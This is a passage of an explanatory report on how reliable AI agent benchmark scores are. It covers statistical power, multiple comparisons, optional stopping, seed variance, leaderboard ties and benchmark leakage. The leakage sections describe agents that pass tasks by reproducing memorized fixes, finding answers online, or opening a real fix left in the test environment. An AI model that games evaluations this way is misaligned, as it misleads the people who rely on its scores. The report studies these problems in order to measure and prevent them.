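| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point gain from 9 to 15. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ, and one or two overall scores give a very poor estimate of it. Task-level results give a better one. In Wang's simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, estimates of run variance from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance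 of estimates made at each task and then averaged.

The calculation ignores task variance, so it applies only to the fixed-benchmark target. Thirty-six full runs can show that one agent is a point better on these 500 tasks. They would be enough for the wider class of tasks only if the gain were the same 1 point at every task. Miller's formula for the number of tasks includes both kinds of variance:

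$$M = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + v_A/N_A + v_B/N_B\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here *v* is each agent's average run variance, *N* is its number of runs per task, and ω² is the task variance of the difference. More runs shrink the last two terms but not ω². Even with unlimited runs, 500 tasks are enough to detect a 1-point gain across the wider class only if the gain's standard deviation across tasks is below about 8 points. The standard deviation would easily exceed that if an upgrade made an agent much better at some tasks and worse at others.

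Miller works through an example with no run variance and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses an ω² of 1/9. Miller assumes that success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the models have a correlation of 0.5, which gives an ω² of 1/12 and lowers the requirement to 727 questions. Most agent benchmarks have far fewer questions than either number.

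### Comparing many agents at once

When two agents are equally good, a significance test at the 5% level will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. Ten equally good agents form 45 pairs, so an evaluator who tests every pair should expect two or three false differences.

*Holm's method* corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the 45 p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by 45, the next with 5% divided by 44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The chance of even one false claim is then at most 5%. The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including any left out of the published report.

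In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine language models (36 pairs) by their scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two models. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

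Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a bigger difference on SWE-bench Verified. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran McNemar's test on all 435 pairs among the top thirty agents. Holm's correction reduced the number of significant differences from 194 to 41.

A leaderboard can report a range of ranks for each agent. If tests show that 3 of 30 agents are better than a given agent and 10 are worse, its rank lies between 4 and 20. The tests still have to account for related tasks, such as those from the same software project. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations.

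### Publishing the best of several runs

In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best of Qwen3-32B's ten full runs with R2E-Gym scored 2.5 points above the average. A developer who published only that run would have gained those 2.5 points without changing the agent. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three runs is on average 1.3 points above the true rate, and the best of ten is 2.3 points above it. No test applied to the published score can reveal that it was selected this way, because the test treats it as the score of an ordinary run.

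Developers can avoid this bias by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing their average. The same bias arises when a developer tries ten versions of a scaffold once each and reports the best score. The developer should instead run the winning version again and report only the new result. Using new tasks for this final test is better still, because the winning version may also suit the particular tasks used to choose it.

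### Stopping when the result looks good

Each time a developer adds tasks and tests again, there is another chance of a false result. A developer whose interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points will be tempted to do this. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 evaluations of game-playing agents in which the true effect was zero, and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval as the results came in. Stopping as soon as the interval excluded zero on the favourable side produced a false claim in 61% of the evaluations. Half of those claims came within 59 hands of play.

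Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, also found that checking a leaderboard repeatedly makes false differences more likely. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way, using Holm's method each time. At least one check produced a false difference in 30% of simulations with McNemar's test and in 51% with a normal approximation. With a single planned check, each test produced a false difference in less than 4% of simulations.

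The simple remedy is to choose the number of tasks and runs beforehand and test once. An evaluator who wants to look earlier needs an *anytime-valid* test, whose error rate stays below 5% however often and whenever anyone checks it. Khosravi and Huo build one from imaginary bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each task, stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on agent A outscoring agent B. The task then multiplies the money by

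$$1 + \lambda\,(s_A - s_B)$$

where *s* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every task and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

In the 500-task example, a gambler who stakes a quarter of the money each time finishes with $1.25^{40} \times 0.75^{25} \approx 5.7$ units, well short of 20. This test needs stronger evidence than a single planned test because it lets the evaluator check the results any number of times. To rank several models at once, Khosravi and Huo combine the bets for all pairs, and their method produced a false claim in only 1.6% of the simulations with six tied models. The method requires the evaluator to choose the models in advance and present the tasks in random order.

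Stopping early can also save a lot of computation. On real results from 395 language models, the method identified the top three using 6.2% of the answers in a full MMLU evaluation, because most of the models were obviously not contenders. For the 20 best models, it needed 31%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that very close models may need almost the full benchmark. Repeated testing is likely to become more common because an agent that rewrites its own code or prompts produces an update to check in every round, as *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out.

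### Judging a training method by one model

Researchers often compare a new training method with an old one by training one model with each. A paired test can show that the new method's model is better, but not that the method itself is, because training again from a different seed would have produced a different model. Adding tasks or evaluation runs doesn't help, since it only measures the same two models more precisely.

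Differences between training seeds can be large. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve other language models, repeated the training with three seeds. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one on a coding test reached 6.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, and accuracy differed more between these runs than it did after any change the study made to the data or recipe. The share of the model's reasoning written in Greek, one of the training's aims, didn't vary at all. The number of seeds a study needs therefore depends on what it measures.

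Comparing two training methods reliably requires training several models with each and treating each trained model as one observation. *MLToolBench* (2026) compared two ways of training an agent by reinforcement learning, using three random seeds for each, and did not use test results to choose among seeds or stages of training. Every model trained with the new method beat every model trained with the old one. The average margin was 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task and 5.0 points on unfamiliar ones. *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents, also used three seeds per method. It found standard deviations below 1.6 points across seeds, and the ranking of the methods was the same for every seed.

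Three seeds are still few. If two methods were equally good, all three models from the new one would beat all three from the old one 1 time in 20 by chance. If the standard deviation between trained models is 2 points, a t-test on three models per method needs a gap of about 4.5 points to show a significant difference. The 20.8-point gain is convincing because it is much larger than that. All the *MLToolBench* models also started from the same partly trained model, so the experiment leaves out any variation from the earlier stages of training.

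### Ties at the top of leaderboards

Agents ranked next to each other at the top of the best-known coding leaderboard have scores much too close for these methods to tell apart. Liu and colleagues compared each of the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified with the next one down, using results from July 2026. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, even without a correction for multiple comparisons, and the typical gap was a single task. On the larger SWE-bench Test set, which has 2,294 tasks and scores ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

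The leading agents mostly solve the same tasks. All of the top ten solved 285 of the 500 tasks and none solved another 51, so they differed on only 164. Removing tasks that the leaders all pass or all fail makes the gaps look bigger but adds no information, because those tasks already have no effect on a paired test. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the spread of the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair differed significantly. They estimate that separating a typical pair near the top would take roughly 26,000 tasks like the current ones.

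A tie of this sort doesn't prove that two agents are equally good. To show that they are, the evaluator would have to choose a margin, such as 2 points, and find that the whole interval lies within it. A lead may also come from the scaffold rather than the model. With nine different scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range more than three times the spread of the top thirty. Different teams built those agents at different times, so the scaffold may not account for all of the range.

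Errors in the tests add to the uncertainty. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used stricter tests to recheck the solutions that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from its top thirty agents. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions. The rejection rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, and still had a spread of about 2 points after allowing for chance. This variation can change the agents' order, whereas a uniform rate would only shrink the gaps between their scores. Neighbouring agents' scores are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

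Correcting the errors reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise. But correcting the errors cut the number of agents statistically indistinguishable from the leader from 23 of the thirty to five. Dong and colleagues recommend publishing *tiers*, groups of agents that the results can't separate, instead of individual ranks. The boundaries depend on the rule used to draw them, though. Liu and colleagues divided the same leaderboard's top thirty into three tiers without Holm's correction and two with it.

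### Would graded credit break the ties?

Dong and colleagues argue that many benchmarks stop separating the best agents because they reduce each run to a pass or a fail. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it meets a limit, so an agent whose query barely meets the limit scores the same as one whose query is ten times faster.

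Their alternative gives zero to a run that fails the basic test and otherwise scores its quality, *J*, against a baseline and a reference solution:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

If the reference solution doubles a program's speed, an agent scores 1 for doubling it and 2 for making it four times as fast. Capping each task's score at 3 stops a few tasks from dominating the average.

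The best evidence that the scoring rule affects whether agents can be told apart comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Its official contest scores divide the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues instead gave a pass for matching the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. The graded score restored the three tiers. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score produced two tiers among newer models, but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every task.

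They also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three times each. Three of the models passed the same number of runs. On a task about optimizing investment portfolios, every run by those three passed, but Claude Opus 5's median solution made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two models' solutions made it only 1.3 times faster.

Dong and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks measure a quantity of this kind, and they found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks. A repaired login check either works or doesn't, so graded credit can't break ties on the leaderboard where they are most severe. Graded credit also helped mainly where pass/fail scoring had stopped separating the leaders. On MLE-bench, the machine-learning benchmark, it reduced the number of tiers from four to three. In the Terminal-Bench rerun, it separated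 only one of the three tied pairs overall, and that separation disappeared when they counted only passing runs.

Graded credit also changes what the score means. An agent that scores 3 on a third of the tasks and fails the rest has the same average as one that matches the reference solution every time, and most users would prefer the second. Dong and colleagues partly avoid this by reporting the pass rate first, then the graded score. They also report cost separately, which may be more useful for choosing between tied agents. Among six agents in the top tier of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median number of tokens per run differed by a factor of seven.

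## How do benchmark answers leak, and how can leakage be detected?

Statistical methods can allow for luck, but they can't show whether an agent worked out its answers or had already seen them. *Leakage*, also called contamination, is the exposure of a model or agent to tasks, answers or tests that it should not have seen. It has four main routes:

- *Training data*: Many benchmarks use public material, and developers train models on text from the same websites. The model may then remember a task or its solution.
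- *The web during a run*: An agent with a search tool may come across a page that contains the question and its answer.
- *The test environment*: The evaluator may leave the solution, or traces of it, on the computer where the agent works.
- *Repeated tuning*: A developer may test many versions of an agent on the same public tasks and keep whatever raises the score. The agent never sees an answer, but each result influences the developer's choices, so the agent gradually comes to fit those tasks.

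### Why a narrow interval gives no protection

Suppose an agent would solve half of a benchmark's tasks unaided but remembers the answers to a fifth of them. It passes the remembered fifth every time and half of the rest, so its expected score is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

A typical full run of 500 tasks gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%, which already excludes the unaided rate of 50%. Leakage is a systematic error, so more runs only narrow the interval around 60%. More tasks don't help either if the same share of them has leaked.

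This calculation assumes that the remembered tasks are of average difficulty. In general, leakage inflates the score by

$$a\,(r-u)$$

where *a* is the share of tasks exposed, *r* is the agent's success rate on those tasks with the exposure, and *u* is what its success rate on the same tasks would have been without it. In the invented 100-task benchmark, remembering the 20 hard tasks inflates the score by 18 points. Remembering 20 of the easy tasks inflates it by only 2, because the agent would have solved most of them anyway, although a fifth of the benchmark has leaked in both cases. Most detection methods look for signs of exposure, which at best give an estimate of *a*.

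### How OpenAI tested for remembered fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had released in 2024, because models had seen some of the tasks and fixes in training and many tests rejected correct work.

OpenAI first noticed signs of leakage in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the option and included a rough guess at which version of Django had introduced it.

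OpenAI then ran a *recall probe*, a test of what a model can reproduce about a task from memory. It used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, tests and original human-written fix, and could adapt its questions to the answers over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the answer contained. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

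All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini, for instance, wrote out the corrected code for a task about checking usernames when given only the task's identifier.

The other published examples are weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix that stops a login function from querying the database when the username is missing. The prompt had already mentioned the missing username, so a programmer could have guessed most of the fix. Claude quoted a comment and the code below it word for word, but these lines were in the old code that the fix deleted, so any agent could read them by opening the file. OpenAI gave no count of affected tasks, so its probe shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much of it they had seen.

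### Flawed tests are a separate problem

The company's other reason came from an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution with any other name fails.
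- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, and checked for features that the description didn't request.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks on which a strong model struggled, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500.

Narrow and wide tests lower scores, while leakage raises them. Fixing either problem would leave the other in place, but they can also interact. An agent that has memorized the original fix can use the function name the test requires, while an equally skilled agent that writes its own correct solution under a different name fails. Gains near the top of the leaderboard, where most of the remaining tasks are ones that agents often fail, may therefore come from more memorization. OpenAI reports evidence that models that had seen a task were more likely to pass it.

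### How much do models remember?

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) measured recall across SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each task description into small pieces, ordered from broad to specific. They gave a model the task's identifier and a few pieces, then revealed more in each round. The model couldn't see the project's files, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its output for correct details that the prompt had not yet contained.

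For every model tested, more than 65% of tasks showed evidence of leakage. On more than 18%, the model reproduced lines of the fix or details of the tests. The 18% figure is better evidence that answers leaked. The 65% appears to include tasks for which a model only named the right file or function, and a model trained extensively on Django code might do that even if its training data didn't include the task.

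*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a method that leaves much less room for guessing. It tested four base models, which have finished their general training but have not yet learned to follow instructions. Each model was given several solved examples and one benchmark question, and was allowed to continue writing after it had answered. Base models tend to carry on in the same format, so it is normal for them to make up further questions. Some of these models instead wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with the correct answers. One copied a programming problem, including the original's typo "examble".

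The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its answer options and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval's programming problems, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

An exact match doesn't always prove leakage. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having memorized it. All four models produced exact matches for between 12% and 15% of the benchmark, but Qin and colleagues don't count these as evidence of leakage. Finding no matches doesn't prove that the training data were clean either, because a model may have memorized a question but not reproduce it in response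 to this prompt.

They also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. This correction is deliberately harsh because it assumes the model could not have solved any leaked question unaided. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100% to 3.7%, far below what a model of its general ability would probably achieve on short programming problems.

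For agents, the most telling evidence of leakage is model output containing rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. During ordinary attempts, an automatic judge found unstated test rules in the model's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these may be good guesses, since vocal ranges appear in many textbooks. But in the earlier experiment that this study repeated, Schaeffer and Räuker found that K3.1 Pro kept applying such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

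### Answers on the web

An agent can also find an answer that its model never saw in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on six sets of medical and scientific questions and distinguishes three degrees of leakage. The mildest is a search result that points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts its questions. The second is a page with the question's wording or source but no answer. The most serious is a page with both the question and its answer.

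They searched the agents' *transcripts*, the step-by-step records of their runs, for all three. They identified the first by web address and the second by overlapping text, and for the third they used a language model to judge whether a page gave the answer away. Checked against human labels on one benchmark, the model found 83% of the leaked answers with no false positives, but that benchmark had only about ten leaked answers.

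Exposure to leaked answers varied greatly between benchmarks and between agents. Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark, but to only about 3% (34 of 1,273) in MedQA. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. A benchmark's leakage rate for one agent may therefore not hold for another.

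The effect of leakage on scores is less certain. The study reports that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, a figure that seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark. Tongyi answered 24.8% of all 149 correctly, but only 20.8% of those with no sign of leakage. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the questions, and those answers could have added at most 2 points to its score. The 20.8% score comes from only 77 questions, so its standard error is about 4.6 points.

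Questions with and without leakage may also differ in difficulty. On MedQA, the agent scored lower when its searches led to benchmark-related pages (88.0%) than when they didn't (92.8%). A plausible explanation is that agents search longer on hard questions and so have more chances to come across such pages. The pages themselves are unlikely to have lowered the agent's score.

### Answers left in the test environment

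OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. When it had probed models for recall of benchmark answers, it had found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later noted that the best pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A different kind of leak affected those public tasks. Each task restores a software project to its state before a particular change, and the agent has to make that change. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* that the environments still held records of the project's later history, including the real fix, which an agent could come across while exploring the project normally.

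To measure the effect, they removed the later history and left the project's working files unchanged. They ran 13 models on both versions with the same scaffold. These are some of the results:

| Model | With later history | Without it | Difference | Tasks solved after opening the real fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 points | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 points | 4.3% |
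| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 points | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 points | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 points | 0.2% |

For the other eight models, the difference was between −0.6 and 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 scored 2.9 points higher than Opus 4.5 with the later history but 3.1 points lower without it, so the leak was large enough to reverse their ranking.

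The transcript-based figures in the last column are a lower bound on exposure. They count only runs in which the agent opened the exact fix, not runs in which it saw a neighbouring change or a revealing description. This may be why Opus 4.6 lost more points than you would expect from the column. GPT-5.4 lost fewer than expected, probably because it would have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

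### Tuning to public tasks

Qin and colleagues use the term "benchmaxxing" for optimizing for a benchmark without training on its test questions, for example by generating similar tasks or guessing what the grader rewards. Recall probes can't detect this, because the model has no test questions to reproduce. The usual sign is a lower score on new or altered tasks, such as those in MaxxBench, which changes the requirements of familiar coding tasks.

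Tuning can also exploit an unnoticed leak. Gupta and colleagues gave four Qwen models an extra instruction to study a project's history before changing its files, which is a sensible habit for a programmer. In environments that leaked the project's later history, the instruction raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%. With neither the later history nor the extra instruction, the model scored 49.7%. A developer comparing prompts on the public tasks could easily have mistaken the increase for a large improvement to the scaffold.

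### Searching for traces of training data

The most direct check for training leakage is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. An *n-gram overlap* search finds matching sequences of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a test item as suspicious if matching eight-word sequences cover more than 80% of it. Benchmark builders can also add a *canary string*, a unique code placed in the benchmark's files. If a model can reproduce the code, its training data probably included one of those files. However, word matching misses paraphrases and translations, and a developer may remove the code but keep the tasks.

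Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data. Even when they can, finding a task there doesn't prove that it affected the model's answer, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

*Likelihood tests* check for leakage using only the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which tend to be higher for text it has trained on. Simple text also gets high probabilities, so the effect is too weak to judge a single task. The tests therefore combine many tasks and compare them with similar text that the model has not seen.

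Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three tests of this general kind on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, or 60%. Each test had a different weakness:

- *LLM Dataset Inference* compares the benchmark with a reference set of unseen text. It worked well when the two were closely matched, but raised false alarms when they differed in style or subject.
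- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* generates its own reference text with a small language model. A benchmark contains too little text to train that model well, so the test missed most real cases.
- *CoDeC* checks whether showing the model other examples from the same dataset helps it predict the next one. The examples usually help with unfamiliar data, but much less if the model has already learned the dataset. In one experiment, CoDeC reported exposure in all 32 cases, although the model had trained on only half of the datasets.

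CoDeC's failure matters because many benchmarks publish both a training set and a test set. Developers may legitimately train on the training set, but a detection method that can't tell the two apart would wrongly flag them as having trained on the test set. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data remains the most reliable evidence.

### When "no evidence of leakage" means little

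A likelihood test may also find nothing because it is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how many tasks a test needs. Let *a* again be the share of tasks exposed, and let *e* be the strength of the signal, which is the gap between the average test scores of seen and unseen tasks, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the leak with a one-sided 5% test, the number of tasks needed is roughly

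$$m \approx \left(\frac{1.64+0.84}{a\,e}\right)^2$$

If a fifth of the tasks have leaked and *e* is 0.5, the test needs about 620 tasks. With 500 tasks it would miss the leak 28% of the time, and with 100 tasks about 74%. If only a twentieth have leaked, it needs almost 10,000 tasks, far more than any agent benchmark described so far contains.

The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable for small audits in all nine set-ups that passed their validity checks, and recommend simulating the planned test instead. They also trained a small model on benchmark questions in several forms. Exact copies left a stronger signal than paraphrases, so a likelihood test is more likely to miss a model trained on reworded tasks.

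### Comparing older and newer tasks

A simpler method is to compare an agent's success rate on tasks from before and after its model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. The model can't have trained on the newer tasks, so a sharp drop at the cutoff suggests leakage.

The drop may also mean that the newer tasks are harder. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 coding tasks that appeared after its release. The newer tasks come from a different benchmark, so these two scores can't show how much of the 30-point gap is due to leakage. The comparison is more informative when benchmark builders write new tasks to match the old ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 re-creation of GSM8K on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%.

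### From exposure to inflation

Evaluators can measure inflation directly if they can remove the leak and run the agent again. Anthropic did this for BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. In tests with several agents working together, its software flagged 11 leaked answers each for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic blocked the pages responsible and repeated those questions. Opus 4.6 still answered 8 of its 11 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to Anthropic's report on the model. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 5 correctly, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%, more than twice the drop for Opus.

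Even these small corrections may be slightly too large, because the company reran only the questions it had flagged, and an agent that answered one correctly the first time might fail the second time by chance. Running every question several times with and without the leak, as Gupta and colleagues did with SWE-Bench Pro, avoids this problem.

Evaluators can make a task harder to recognize, which is easier than removing what a trained model has memorized. Chen and colleagues changed the names, layout and some of the code in SWE-bench Verified's projects without changing what the programs do. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for three models. A fourth model's rate fell by 14.4 points, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. These drops are much smaller than the share of tasks with signs of leakage, which was 65%.

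They are still an imperfect measure of inflation. An agent may remember the idea behind a fix even when every name has changed, which makes the drop too small, or it may lose legitimate knowledge of how Django is organized, which makes the drop too large. To check whether the changes simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's success rate stayed at 17.3%. That is reassuring, but 17.3% is only 19 solved tasks. The same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. A similar loss here would be about five tasks, which chance could hide.

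## Do newly written and private tasks prevent leakage?

Evaluators can block most memorized answers by testing on *fresh tasks*, which were written or published after the model's training cutoff, or on *held-out tasks*, whose content they keep private. But constantly replacing tasks leaves few for each test, and the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones.

### How continuous collection works

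LiveCodeBench pioneered this approach with short programming problems. According to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, it collects new problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces and records when each was posted, so evaluators can restrict a model's score to problems posted after its training cutoff.

Tasks for coding agents are harder to collect, because each one needs a working copy of a whole software project. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the process at the company Nebius:

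1. *Gather recent changes.* They downloaded about 450,000 proposed code changes from over 30,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept accepted changes that resolved a single reported problem and included tests, which left about 153,400. The problem report becomes the agent's instruction, and the tests become the grader.
2. *Build the environments.* A language model reads each project's installation files, writes a recipe for installing it and corrects the recipe if it fails. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
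3. *Check the tests.* Software runs the tests before and after applying the original fix. At least one test must fail beforehand, and every test must pass afterwards if it failed or passed before. After this step, 21,336 tasks remained.
4. *Date each task.* The team records when the problem report and the fix appeared.
5. *Score the models.* The leaderboard marks a score as potentially contaminated if it includes tasks created before the model's release. This is stricter than using the training cutoff, which developers don't always publish.

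*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a similar benchmark built at Microsoft. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. An agent sets up a separate environment for each task and can install only software versions that existed on the task's date, because later versions often break old code. The team runs each task's tests several times and drops tasks with inconsistent results. By early 2026, SWE-bench-Live had added datasets for other programming languages and for Windows.

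A regularly updated benchmark can still include tasks that predate a model's training cutoff. The first release of SWE-bench-Live covered January 2024 to April 2025, so training data collected through the end of 2024 could include most of its tasks.

Choosing tasks by date also doesn't stop an agent from finding the answer during a run, because a project publishes its fix as soon as it accepts the change. Nebius turns off web search for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. According to the leaderboard page, SWE-rebench (2026), a third agent, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked that Junie's runs had not relied on web search beyond the task's original GitHub repository. Leaving the original repository out of this check is a weakness, because the real fix appears there.

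Developers can also train on similar tasks. Nebius publishes tasks from its collection process for this purpose, including about 32,100 in *SWE-rebench-V2*. A model trained on them has practised the benchmark's format, even if it has never seen the answers to the next month's tasks.

### How precise is a monthly score?

With 50 new tasks in a month and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way.

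SWE-rebench's February 2026 edition had 57 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and the leaderboard gives a standard error of 0.66 points, which covers only the variation between full runs. The model solved 34 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none. If the 57 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger population, these results imply a standard error of about 6 points, nine times the listed figure. The resulting 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 77% and contains the scores of the next 24 entries on the leaderboard. Paired comparisons could distinguish some of these entries, because the agents attempted the same tasks.

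Nebius has since moved to larger editions. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a set of 110 tasks covering March, April and part of May 2026, which reduces the margin of error for a success rate near 50% to about 9 points. A margin of 3 points would require about 1,070 tasks, or 21 months of collection at 50 a month. By then, newly trained models could have seen the oldest tasks in training. Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026) reports that the whole collection had grown to 860 tasks by June 2026, but only those newer than a model's training cutoff count for that model.

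### When a new edition is harder or easier

Suppose a new edition of the hypothetical 100-task benchmark had 20 easy tasks instead of 40, and 40 hard tasks instead of 20. The agent's expected score would fall from 58% to 42%, as in the first section. This drop would look like evidence that the old tasks had leaked, even though none had and the agent was the same.

Scores on real editions can differ by as much. The table compares some of SWE-rebench's February scores with scores from the January edition, which had 48 tasks. The January scores come from the leaderboard page, the news site AI-Radar and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*.

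| Model | January 2026 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

Besides changing the tasks, Nebius removed an 80-step limit, took worked examples out of the prompt and, for some tasks, told the agent the names of functions that the tests call. The first two changes applied to Nebius's own scaffold. Claude Code, which has its own scaffold, improved by only 5.5 points with Opus 4.6, from 52.9% to 58.4%. This suggests much of the general rise came from the new scaffold settings, but the editions are too small to be sure.

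Scores can also fall without leakage. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5% on the December 2025 edition and 46.7% on the January edition. Its training ended before either set of tasks appeared, so it could not have memorized the December answers.

### Separating difficulty from leakage

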